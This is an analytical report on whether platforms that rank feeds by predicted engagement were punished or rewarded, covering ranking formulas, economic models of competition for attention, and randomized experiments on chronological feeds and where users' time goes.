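# Engagement-maximizing recommender systems: were the platforms punished or rewarded?

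## How engagement ranking works and what would count as punishment or reward

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or accounts, for each user. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X all use one. Engagement means measured user behaviour: watch time, clicks, likes, comments, shares and return visits. A company practises engagement maximization when it ranks items mainly by how much engagement it predicts they will produce. The largest platforms have done this in some form for more than a decade. In that time they have faced scandals, advertiser boycotts, lawsuits, youth-safety laws and proceedings under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. They have also earned a great deal of money. Whether the practice cost them more than it earned them is partly a factual question,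 and the answer depends on what the practice is and how it produces revenue.

### How a feed comes together

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, describes the design that platforms commonly use. A platform holds billions of posts, and no computer can score them all for every user quickly enough for the app to open without delay. A fast, rough procedure therefore gathers candidates first, typically a few hundred. X gathers about 1,700 per request, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from strangers, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the code that X published in 2025.

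A machine-learning model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely the user is to take each of several actions. At LinkedIn, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), these include a like, a comment, a share and a "long dwell", meaning that the user stays on the post beyond a set time. The model relies mainly on past behaviour, using how similar people responded to similar posts. Narayanan calculates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record on more than half a million videos. The predictions are still poor for any one person and post, though they are powerful in aggregate over millions of people. Users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok.

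The system combines the predictions into a ranking score and sorts the candidates by it. X does some filtering before ranking and some after, removing posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that its classifiers flag as unsafe. Platforms also vary the posters and topics in a feed and demote certain material, showing it to fewer people without deleting it. Small demotions can have large effects. In a simulated network, Narayanan found that a 10% cut in the chance of users seeing a post barely changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. Finally, X inserts advertisements among the ranked posts.

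Users' reactions to the feed become training data for the next model. LinkedIn's engineers train their existing ranking model on three weeks of feed data and then update it daily, so each new version learns from reactions to posts that the previous version selected. Creators adjust too. Videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate TikTok after the company lifted its limit on length. Narayanan suggests this is because viewers are more likely to finish a short video and finishing raises its score, which gives creators an incentive to make more of them. Short videos can therefore dominate without anyone at the company deciding to favor them.

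### The ranking score

In general form, the score of one item for one user is

S = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₙwₙ + T × w_T

Each p is the predicted probability that the user takes a given action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. T is the predicted watch time in seconds, and w_T is the weight of one second. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities, which are forecasts, from the weights, which are a judgment made by the platform. This distinction is the most important one for questions of responsibility.

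An invented example shows how much that judgment matters. Suppose a recommender is choosing which of three videos to put at the top of one person's feed: a cat clip, a quarrel about parking or a documentary. One set of weights favours comments (like 1, comment 10, second of viewing 0.002). The other favours viewing time (like 1, comment 1, second of viewing 0.02).

| Video | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Expected viewing | Score, comment-heavy weights | Score, time-heavy weights |
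|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat clip | 0.30 | 0.01 | 15 s | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Parking quarrel | 0.05 | 0.08 | 10 s | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Documentary | 0.10 | 0.01 | 60 s | 0.32 | 1.31 |

Under the comment-heavy weights, the quarrel scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.08 × 10 + 10 × 0.002 = 0.87 and comes first, with the documentary last. The time-heavy weights reverse the order, even though the videos, the user and the predictions are the same. A demotion lowers the finished score. If the company multiplies the quarrel's 0.87 by 0.4, its score falls to 0.35, which puts it behind the cat clip but still ahead of the documentary.

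TikTok's formula has this shape, or had it in 2021. In December of that year the New York Times columnist Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, described an internal document written for the company's employees. It gave the score as

P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times did not define the terms. The DeepLearning.AI commentary *What Makes TikTok Tick* interprets P and E as a model's predictions and V as the value TikTok places on each kind of behaviour, which would make V the weight. According to Gizmodo, the document calls the equation "highly simplified", so it is safer to treat the equation as a rough description of the system than as a specification.

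The published numbers come from X. In 2023, when it was still Twitter, it became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* The formula gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes. Negative feedback had a weight of −74 and reporting a post −369, according to a table reproduced on the blog of PostEverywhere, a software vendor. At those rates, a 0.1% chance of a report cancels out about a 74% chance of a like. X published new weights in August 2026 and, as Li and Gao record, cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0.

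The list of predicted actions has also changed. In 2023 Narayanan thought it was good that Twitter's formula seemed to ignore whether people merely paused over a post, because ranking by pauses rewards posts that people stare at but would never choose to share. The code that X released in January 2026 includes a prediction of dwell time, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify.

The models that make the predictions are changing faster than the formulas that combine them. X now makes its predictions with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a recommender system that gathers and ranks candidates with a single model but still adds up the scores for separate tasks with fixed weights.

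### Maximizing as a matter of degree

No large feed simply maximizes a single measure of engagement. Narayanan writes that the code that calculates engagement may be a small fraction of the whole, although he regards it as the core logic. Facebook's 2018 formula also adjusted an item's score for how close the user was to the person posting, which he reads as a deliberate preference for friends and family even where it reduced short-term engagement. The TikTok document listed four goals: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". A company can also include signals other than engagement, such as users' survey answers or a rating of an article's quality.

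Some of this still serves engagement, but over a longer period. A varied feed protects the platform when it guesses wrong about what a user wants, and satisfied users come back. *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm* (Carrigan, 2021) quotes the newsletter Protocol, which reported that the "ultimate goal" in TikTok's document was to increase daily active users through better retention and more time per visit. That goal is compatible with "long-term user value" but sets no limit on use.

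One company tunes harder for engagement than another when predicted engagement makes up more of its ranking score and fewer other considerations can override it. Outsiders can rarely measure this. X's code is unusually open, but even there Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Anyone who claims to know which platform maximizes engagement hardest should therefore acknowledge that the evidence is partial.

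### From attention to advertising revenue

Platforms want engagement because they sell advertising. Companies tune for session length, engagement and return visits because these measure the attention they can sell to advertisers, according to an essay on algorithmic feeds from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Longer sessions raise revenue mostly by making room for more advertisements. If a feed carries one advertisement every two minutes, a user who stays for 40 minutes sees 20 of them, and one who stays for 30 minutes sees 15. Revenue is the number of advertisements shown times the average price of each.

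Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, showed 10% more advertisements in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at a 14% higher average price (Meta, 2026). Multiplied together, these increases give growth of about 25%, close to the 26% by which revenue rose, to $64.60 billion. The number of people using its apps each day grew by only 3%, so most of the extra advertisements went to existing users, who visited for longer, visited more often or saw more advertisements in the same amount of time. The totals don't show how much each of these contributed. The second quarter was similar, with 14% more advertisements at a 12% higher price.

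Not all of this is due to the feed. According to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, Meta attributes "substantial incremental advertising revenue" to its AI investments, through stronger engagement and better-targeted recommendations. But Meta also says that its advertising models and AI-based understanding of users helped raise clicks on Facebook ads by 8.3%. Better matching of ads to people can raise revenue without anyone spending more time in the app.

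### Who adopted it, and when

Recommender systems began in shops. Amazon used one in the late 1990s to suggest further purchases, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media came later, mostly on the dates that Narayanan gives:

- Facebook: a hand-written formula called EdgeRank in 2010, then machine learning, with a new score for "meaningful social interactions" in 2018.
- YouTube: predicted clicks until 2012, expected watch time afterwards.
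- Twitter, now X: an algorithmically ranked feed from 2016.
- TikTok: a feed built around recommendation from its launch in 2016.
- Instagram: by 2023, in the middle of a shift from followed accounts towards recommended posts.

Most of these dates fall before the largest penalties. That makes comparison difficult, because few big platforms went without engagement ranking to show what such a company would have earned.

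### Telling punishment from reward

Four questions help sort the evidence: was the penalty for engagement ranking or for something else, how large was it compared with the gain, did the company change what it optimizes, and did rivals copy the practice or avoid it? The answers can conflict. For example, a very large fine is closer to an operating cost than a deterrent if the company doesn't change its ranking score and no rivals are deterred.

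A fine on a company that ranks by engagement is not necessarily a fine for ranking by engagement. Meta's third-quarter results included a $9.89 billion charge for an agreement with 52 attorneys general over teen mental health. On the day Meta reported them, according to TheWrap, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on the company for misleading Facebook users about data privacy. The larger penalty is weak evidence of punishment for ranking, since a company can mislead people about their data while showing them posts in chronological order. The teen agreement is more relevant, though cases of this kind usually concern addictive design, the term regulators and plaintiffs use for features said to cause compulsive use. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) lists the features the European Commission named in its preliminary findings against TikTok: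 infinite scroll, autoplay, persistent push notifications and "highly personalized recommender systems". A company could remove the first three without changing its ranking score.

A penalty should be compared with the extra money that engagement ranking brings in, beyond what a less absorbing feed would have earned. Meta's accounts do not show that figure, but they do allow comparisons with total revenue and profit. The teen agreement provides for payments of up to about $18.59 billion over ten years, and at the third quarter's pace Meta takes in that much revenue in about 26 days. The burden looks heavier against profit, since the $9.89 billion charge reduced the quarter's operating income by 43%. If engagement ranking accounted for 5% of revenue, a number chosen purely for illustration, it would bring in $3.2 billion a quarter and cover the whole agreement in about a year and a half. Lost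 users, departing advertisers and a lower share price would also count as punishment.

A change in what the company optimizes is harder to establish than a change in the product. TikTok's default screen-time setting of 60 minutes a day for minors, which Isola describes, changes the interface and need not change the ranking. New ranking weights are better evidence, but they may change less than expected. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 system and simulated it on posts about the 2024 US election. Adjusting the weights did little to close the gap in exposure between posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility sources, and sometimes widened it. A rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did narrow the gap. The simulation covers only one platform and one kind of harm, but it is a reason not to treat every announced reweighting as a change in what the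 company optimizes. A company that replaces one measure of engagement with a better one has also not been forced to stop optimizing for engagement. YouTube, for example, stopped ranking by clicks in 2012 because clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails.

Imitation by rivals is in some ways the most telling evidence, because rivals have their own money at stake and could see the penalties coming. It still needs careful interpretation, since a rival may copy a format, such as short vertical video, without adopting the objective behind it. It may also copy out of fear of losing users, while privately wishing that nobody had started. The opposite case is unilateral restraint, in which one company gives up engagement while its rivals do not. The relevant evidence then is whether its users and advertisers stayed.

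## Economic models of platforms competing for attention

A company that limits engagement when its rivals do not will lose revenue to them if its users switch to another app, but not if they spend the time asleep. Economists and computer scientists have modeled this choice. Their models can show which conditions make maximizing engagement profitable and which make it backfire, but not what happened to any real company.

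### Scarce attention and business stealing

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models platforms that choose only how addictive to make their services. A more addictive service gives users less total value but makes each additional minute more valuable. Users are therefore less willing to join such a service, but stay longer if they do. Examples of addictive features include infinite scroll and intrusive notifications. Users see how addictive each service is, join as many as they like and divide a limited amount of time among them. The services are free, and a platform's revenue rises with the time users spend on it.

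In one version, the user's benefit from a service is v(a − d), where a is the time she spends there, d is the service's addictiveness, and v is a function that rises at a decreasing rate. Addictiveness works like tolerance to a drug, because she must spend d more units of time to get the same satisfaction.

In the functions behind the paper's charts, the benefit from a service is 1 − e^−(a − d), where a is the time a user spends on it and d is its addictiveness. Each unit of time she spends reduces her net benefit by 0.5. Suppose she has 0.6 units of time, little enough that she would use it all even on a service with no addictive features. A monopolist already gets all her time, so it sets addictiveness at zero, and her net benefit is 0.15. Now suppose there are two platforms. If both stay at zero, each gets 0.3 units and her net benefit is 0.22. But if one raises its addictiveness to 0.07,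 it gets 0.335 units and leaves its rival with 0.265. Gaining attention only by taking it from a rival is called business stealing. The rival does the same, and they end up at 0.07 each, because beyond that point she would drop one of them. Each platform again gets 0.3 units, but her net benefit has halved to 0.11, which is less than she got with the monopolist.

The result can reverse when the user has time to spare. A monopolist then makes its platform more addictive to take more of her time, until she is barely willing to stay. If there were a competitor, she could switch to it. Competition can therefore raise or lower addictiveness, and harm is most likely when addictive features mainly move time between apps. Adding platforms has much the same effect as shortening the day, because the user must divide the same hours among more services.

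This is also why caps on use help in the model. If the user has time to spare, some cap on her total time makes competing platforms less addictive and leaves her better off, because they gain less by keeping her longer. Some addictiveness remains, since the platforms can still take time from each other. A suitable limit on each platform separately would remove it. Users will not solve the problem by setting their own limits, because one person's limit does not affect the platforms' design, so nobody has a reason to be the first to set one.

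These results depend on the assumption that features that hold attention make a service less valuable. Ichihashi and Kim also solve the case in which a feature makes the service both better and harder to stop using, and find that competition then improves quality. Their model also assumes that users foresee their own overuse and avoid a service that would leave them worse off.

### Users who watch more than they want to

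Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that wants to make people happy but can observe only what they do. Each user has two decision-makers, one impulsive and one reflective. The impulsive one moves to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective one knows how much the person wants to watch and decides whether to open the app, but it can end a session only when the current item doesn't appeal to the impulsive one.

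After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self carries on with probability p, which the three researchers call moreishness. An item is worth v while the reflective self is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes could have earned W elsewhere. The expected number of items in a session is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the user's expected welfare is

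S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session the user wants and the second covers the part she would rather have skipped. If S is negative, she does not open the app.

With the illustrative values v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the user wants about ten items and gains 0.5 from each.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
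| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Engagement rises by half while the user's welfare falls from 5 to 0. A company that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until she stopped using the app. Engagement peaks at the point where she gets no benefit from it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds whenever only moreishness changes.

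More absorbing content can also be better. If an item's value rises with its moreishness p, as 1.5 + 0.4p, the user's welfare increases from 5 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero in the longest sessions, of nearly 19 items. Raising engagement therefore benefits the user up to p = 0.5, but session length alone does not show where that point is.

The threat of losing users restrains a company less than it may seem. A platform that knew its users well could push them almost to the point of leaving and keep nearly all the engagement. Users may also lose out by leaving if everyone else stays. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)* describes a 2026 model in which harmful networks grow because users compete for likes, followers and status. This is a collective trap, in which people use a product because others do. Students in an experiment reported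 in UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) would have paid to have TikTok switched off for everyone.

### What creators do in response

In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), creators choose the content, whereas in the models so far it was fixed or controlled by the platform. Each creator can invest in quality, which takes a lot of effort and pleases users, or in tricks such as clickbait, which take little effort and annoy them. Both raise engagement. The platform shows each user the item with the highest predicted engagement among those the user would tolerate, and a creator earns something only if the platform picks their item.

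In the simplest case, all users are alike, tricks take no effort, and even a post made with no effort gives users some pleasure. Creators competing under engagement ranking add tricks until users are about to leave, so users gain nothing. If the platform picked posts at random, no creator would bother with tricks or quality, and users would keep the small pleasure of effortless posts. Engagement ranking is therefore worse for users than random selection. For users who differ, Immorlica and colleagues construct some cases where it is worse and others where it is not.

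A second result is that engagement ranking can hurt the platform itself by producing less engagement than ranking by quality. This happens when users differ widely in how much clickbait they tolerate. Each creator then aims at one group and, expecting to win only a small share of the audience, has little reason to invest in quality. In one example with two creators and N sharply different groups, the average quality that users consume is two thirds under quality ranking and at most 1/N under engagement ranking. When users are identical, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking. Platforms also cannot observe quality directly, so to rank by it they would have to rely on something like users' ratings.

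Evidence from real posts only weakly supports the model's prediction that better content will also contain more tricks. In a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, angrier tweets attracted more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. But the test uses likes to measure quality, and likes are a form of engagement.

Relevance alone does not solve the problem either. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) includes a case in which the feed only matches viewers with the categories they prefer. In that case, creators get their audience whether or not they make an effort, so quality collapses.

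### Advertising or subscription

Ichihashi and Kim model platforms that charge a fixed price for access. In their model, addictiveness falls to zero, because a platform can charge more for a better service and gains nothing from longer sessions. But if users' total time is fixed and there are at least two platforms, users are better off with free, addictive services. They can threaten to drop one app and spend the time on the other, and the threat is more credible when the other app rewards extra minutes, so platforms must offer users more to keep them.

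Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* that platforms often show ads instead of charging users because some users trust ads too much. In their model, sophisticated users judge ads correctly, while naive users underestimate how often an ad makes a poor product look good. Naive users buy more after seeing ads, so advertisers will pay to reach them. Unless naive users' beliefs are close to correct, the platform chooses a free service with so many ads that sophisticated users stay away. Both groups are worse off because naive users buy things they should not, and their extra demand raises prices for everyone.

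Competition between platforms only partly corrects this, because naive users overvalue the ads and so do not punish a platform for showing too many. A tax on digital advertising revenue can help. The model fixes the total time each user spends, so it explains how many ads a platform shows but not how long a feed keeps people watching.

In *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026), higher advertising revenue makes a platform want a wider audience, including people who value the content little. To reach them, the platform must leave more of the benefit to keener customers. The amount it gives up grows with quality, which gives it a reason to lower quality. In one example, quality falls to zero and the service becomes free for everyone once advertising revenue passes about 0.37 in the model's units. If each item costs something to provide, quality first rises and then falls as advertising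 revenue grows.

### The restraint game

The choice facing two rivals fits in a small table. The figures are invented annual profits in billions of dollars, with company A's first.

| | B restrains | B maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **A maximizes** | 12, 7 | 9, 9 |

Platforms A and B each earn $2 billion more by maximizing engagement, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both maximize and earn $9 billion each, although they would each earn $10 billion if both held back. Ichihashi and Kim find the same pattern when addictive features are costly enough to develop. All the platforms would earn more under a common cap on addictiveness, but none gains by adopting the cap alone.

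A platform may also be more tempted to serve addictive content when its rivals do. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) works through an example in which Instagram's competitors serve more addictive content. The competitors hold users for longer but attract fewer new visits, and Instagram's most profitable response is to become more addictive too.

Penalties change these numbers. A company that cares only about expected profit will give up a practice if

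probability of the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the practice

The gain is how much more a platform earns by maximizing engagement than by restraining it, added up over the years before the penalty. If the gain is $2 billion a year and the chance of being caught is one in four, the penalty must exceed $8 billion to outweigh the gain if it is imposed after one year, and $40 billion if it is imposed after five. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company that gains 5% of turnover a year from engagement ranking (also an invented figure), a single fine at that ceiling would outweigh the gain only if it were certain and imposed within about 14 months.

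The penalty must also depend on what the company does next. Once a company is certain to pay for past conduct, stopping saves it none of that money. The prospect of further penalties for continuing does deter it.

The effect of a penalty depends on who faces it as well as on its size. If only A faces an expected penalty of $3 billion a year for maximizing engagement, A does better by restraining, but B has no reason to change. Users move to B's more absorbing app, so A's profit falls from $9 billion to $7 billion and B's rises from $9 billion to $12 billion. If both companies face the same expected penalty, both restrain, neither pays and each earns $10 billion. A rule that binds the whole industry can therefore leave companies with higher profits than no rule would, while a penalty on one company rewards its rival. A company facing a penalty alone has reason to want its rivals bound as well,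 which is the logic of the contingent payment in Meta's 2026 settlement with the US states.

The companies lose their interest in a common rule if maximizing increases the total time people spend. If the extra minutes come out of sleep, for example, the bottom-right cell changes from 9 each to 11 each. Each company still maximizes, but a rule that restrains both would cost each of them $1 billion a year, and they would probably fight it. However, a large company's support for a rule does not prove that maximizing leaves total time unchanged. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025), which argues for a tax on attention capture, reports the argument that very large platforms can bear compliance costs more easily. A market leader might therefore welcome a rule because it burdens smaller rivals.

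*Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (Eshaghi Gordji, Berahman and Eshaghi, 2026) argues that regulators should sometimes ban a harmful feature outright because no finite fine will eliminate it. That conclusion follows almost directly from the paper's assumption that firms choose every available option with some probability, however unprofitable it is. The paper's game also differs from the one above. In its numerical example, a platform earns 7 if both platforms use safe designs and only 1 if it keeps the harmful design while its rival uses the safe one. The difficulty is reaching the safe outcome, which neither platform would then want to leave, so a temporary intervention could be enough. In the game above, business stealing would bring the harmful design back as soon as the rule lapsed.

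### When restraint pays

Restraint can be profitable, even without a penalty for maximizing engagement, if it keeps users for longer. Suppose users spend 30 minutes a day on a restrained feed and 2% of them leave each month, so the average user stays for 50 months. On a maximizing feed, they spend 40 minutes a day. If 3% leave each month, the average stay drops to 33 months and the company gets about 11% less attention from each user over their whole stay. If only 2.5% leave, it gets 7% more. Leaving aside the greater value of early revenue, restraint is more profitable when maximizing raises the departure rate by a larger proportion than it raises daily use.

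A company could easily miss this, because a test lasting a few weeks would show the extra ten minutes at once but very little of the difference in departures. A test on a small group of users would also fail to show the effect that Immorlica and colleagues describe, because creators would not change their work for such a small part of the audience. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that engagement ranking may fail to keep users in the long run, especially where platforms compete, although their model contains only one platform.

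Reputation could help a restrained company attract users as well as keep them. *Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement*, by Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein, argues that more choice makes some firms more likely to compete by offering safer and better platforms. Ichihashi and Kim find the opposite when attention is scarce. The difference lies partly in whether users choose an app for its safety or drift towards whichever one holds their attention. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a user who could join only one platform would pick one with no addictive features. Real users keep several apps, so each app can take time from the others after users have joined.

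Platforms can also earn revenue from subscriptions. Bhargava (2023) asks whether a paid platform designed for users' well-being could compete with a free one that sells attention, and concludes that it could, with qualifications. The recent trend in video streaming is less encouraging. Acemoglu and colleagues cite figures showing that, among services offering plans with and without advertising, 46% of subscriptions in 2025 were to the plan with advertising.

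### Assumptions open to test

How a company fares when it holds back from maximizing engagement depends first on where its users' time goes instead. Researchers can measure this by paying people to use one app less and recording what they do with the freed time. Economists call the share of that time that goes to a particular rival the diversion ratio. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) derives the prediction that diversion should be higher for products that take up a large share of people's time. High diversion between feeds would support the business-stealing account. If most of the time went to sleep or conversation, a company that held back would lose attention, but its rivals would gain little of it.

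Experiments can also test whether people use these apps more than they want to. In one experiment, self-control problems explained an estimated 31% of participants' social media use on average, or 48 minutes a day, according to the Hamilton Project. That fits the two-selves model better than one in which every minute reflects a considered choice. It does not show how much of the 48 minutes comes from ranking, since notifications and habit could produce the same pattern. Isolating the effect of ranking requires an experiment that changes the ranking and measures both time spent and welfare.

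Departure rates are harder to test, because the effect may take years to appear and users with friends on the app may stay even if they dislike the feed. Testing how creators respond requires a change across the whole platform, which leaves no unaffected group of creators for comparison. The probability of a penalty is the least testable. Companies have to judge it from a few cases, and each new verdict or settlement can change their estimate.

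## Randomized experiments on ranking, time spent and user welfare

Randomized experiments can measure how much less time people spend on a less absorbing feed, where they spend that time instead and, in part, whether they are better off. Researchers randomly assign people to different feeds, or pay a random subset to stay off an app, and compare the groups. Because assignment is random, a systematic difference between the groups comes from the feed rather than from the kind of person who would have chosen it.

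### Turning ranking off

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta's researchers and a group of outside academics ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, Andy Guess of Princeton and colleagues gave some users a non-personalized feed with the newest posts first and left others with the usual ranked feed. They published the results in *Science* in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* The participants were US adults who had accepted an invitation at the top of their feeds, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). The researchers surveyed them up to five times and asked permission to track their online activity outside Meta's apps.

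Over three months, the chronological feed reduced time spent by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). People also liked, commented and reshared less. Twitter kept some users on a chronological timeline for comparison and found that about 38% fewer posts appeared on their screens each day.

If Meta's revenue fell in proportion to time spent, by 10% to 20%, it would lose $6.5 billion to $12.9 billion a quarter at the level of the third quarter of 2026. Less than nine months of such losses would equal everything Meta may have to pay over ten years under its agreement with the attorneys general on teen mental health. The real loss could be smaller, because advertisers might bid more for the remaining space and Meta could show more advertisements per minute. It could also be larger, because Instagram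 has moved towards recommending posts from strangers, which a feed of only followed accounts would exclude.

However, the comparison is between ranking and no ranking. A company that ranked posts partly by survey answers or quality ratings would presumably keep some of that time. The 20% is therefore closer to the value of ranking as a whole than to the reward for optimizing it heavily for engagement.

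Removing a single feature cost Facebook much less. A companion experiment with 193,880 consenting users hid all reshared posts from one group. People with an unchanged feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average US user, and people without reshares spent 64% more, which is a fall of about 5%. (Iyer also gives 73% as the fall in time under the chronological feed, apparently by confusing it with this figure.)

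X may be different. Gauthier and colleagues assigned active X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed effects on engagement.

The Meta experiments found no significant political effects. On Facebook, the chronological feed lowered the share of posts from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 48.1% and almost halved exposure to uncivil posts. It also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. But it did not significantly change polarization, knowledge of the election or political participation. Two other experiments, one that hid reshares and one that cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third, also had no significant effect on polarization.

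These findings favor companies accused of dividing the electorate, and Meta helped produce them. The project asked Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor, to assess its rigor. He called the studies rigorous and carefully checked but, according to Iyer, also said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. The studies provide little evidence that chronological feeds reduce polarization, though they covered only one country during one unusually heated election, and three months may be too short to change political attitudes.

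### Where the lost time goes

When Facebook and Instagram became less absorbing, users spent more time on rival platforms, which had changed nothing to attract them. Participants with a chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. That was an extra 2.19 and 5.63 hours over the three-month study, or about a minute and a half and just under four minutes a day. The model of business stealing predicts this shift when only one company restrains itself. Hiding reshares, which reduced the feed's appeal less, did not significantly increase time spent on other social media.

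Goodman and colleagues measured diversion directly. They took a representative sample of Facebook and Instagram users, offered randomly chosen members money to spend less time on one of the apps, and tracked their phones to see what they did instead.

| Where the time went | Time given up on Facebook | Time given up on Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The other Meta app or Snapchat | 6% | 16% |
| All other apps | 55% | 55% |
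| Offline activities | 39% | 29% |

Among apps, games gained the most time from Facebook, and YouTube gained the most from Instagram. If these shares carry over to a less absorbing feed and Meta gave up ten minutes of a Facebook user's day, about four would go to life offline and six to other apps, only some of which rank a feed by engagement. This combines the two cases in the restraint game, since rivals gain some of the lost time but part of it leaves the industry. A rule binding every platform would therefore return only some of Meta's lost minutes, which gives the company some reason to resist even a common rule.

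Goodman and colleagues worked for Meta in the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) antitrust case against the company. Meta argued that it competes with everything else people do with their time, while the FTC counted only Snapchat as a close competitor. High diversion to games and offline activities supports Meta's argument. Meta did not fund the paper, but the connection makes a second source valuable.

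For *Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, Aridor (2022) recruited 410 people in March 2021, mostly through university laboratories, and tracked their devices for five weeks. He used parental-control software to block either Instagram or YouTube on their Android phones for one or two weeks. Participants had been spending about 30 minutes a day on Instagram and 49 on YouTube. Without Instagram, they spent 22.7% more time on other social apps and 10.4% more on communication apps, though the second increase was only marginally significant. Without YouTube, they spent 15.1% more time on social apps but no measurable extra time on other entertainment apps. Both groups used their phones less overall. The published version, *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy* (Aridor, 2025), reports that participants shifted substantially to activities away from screens.

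In both experiments, much of the time people stopped spending on an app went offline, and people switched between apps of quite different kinds. Goodman and colleagues found that YouTube gained more of Instagram's lost time than any other app, while Aridor found no statistically significant movement from Instagram to entertainment apps such as YouTube. His estimate was positive but imprecise, so his sample size may explain the disagreement. Facebook and TikTok looked like the closest substitutes for Instagram in his data. He concludes that the market is wider than the FTC claimed and narrower than Meta claimed.

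Blocking an app or paying someone to avoid it is different from making its feed duller. People may look for their friends' photographs elsewhere if they cannot open Instagram, but may just put the phone down if its feed bores them.

### What the time is worth to users

By the usual economic measure, users get a lot of value from these apps. Goodman and colleagues used how much people cut their use when paid to do so to estimate the average net value per user, which was about $3.40 a day for Facebook and $2.10 for Instagram. Watching advertisements costs users the equivalent of $0.70 a day on Facebook and $0.20 on Instagram.

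The estimate of how advertisements affect use draws on an experiment that Meta has run since 2013, in which a randomly chosen group sees none. The normal quantity of advertisements reduces use by only 2.0 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.62 on Instagram. A 10% increase in advertising would reduce the time users spend on Facebook by about 0.9% and on Instagram by about 0.4%. Users therefore punish heavier advertising only slightly, and a company that showed fewer advertisements would gain little extra time.

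The dollar values assume that people use the apps about as much as they want to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2021), with separate treatments for habit and for lack of self-control. If people keep using an app less after researchers stop paying them to cut down, habit was sustaining some of their use. If they choose to set limits on themselves, they expect that without them they would use the app more than they want to. The Hamilton Project's estimate that self-control problems explain 31% of social media use comes from this experiment. If people would rather avoid nearly a third of their use, the payment they demand for giving up time on the apps overstates how much that time benefits them.

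The posts that ranking selects can also be unpleasant to read. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-ranked timeline with a reverse-chronological one. After each tweet, users reported how they felt about their own political side and the other. Tweets from the ranked timeline tended to leave them feeling better about their own side and worse about the other. Milli and colleagues also found that the political tweets Twitter recommended made users angry or sad, as Stray and colleagues note.

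This does not contradict the null results on polarization from Facebook and Instagram, because a post can briefly irritate someone without changing her opinion of her political opponents. The irritation still affects her welfare, since the feed may produce it many times a day. A ranking score based on predicted replies does not distinguish between replies made out of pleasure and those made out of annoyance.

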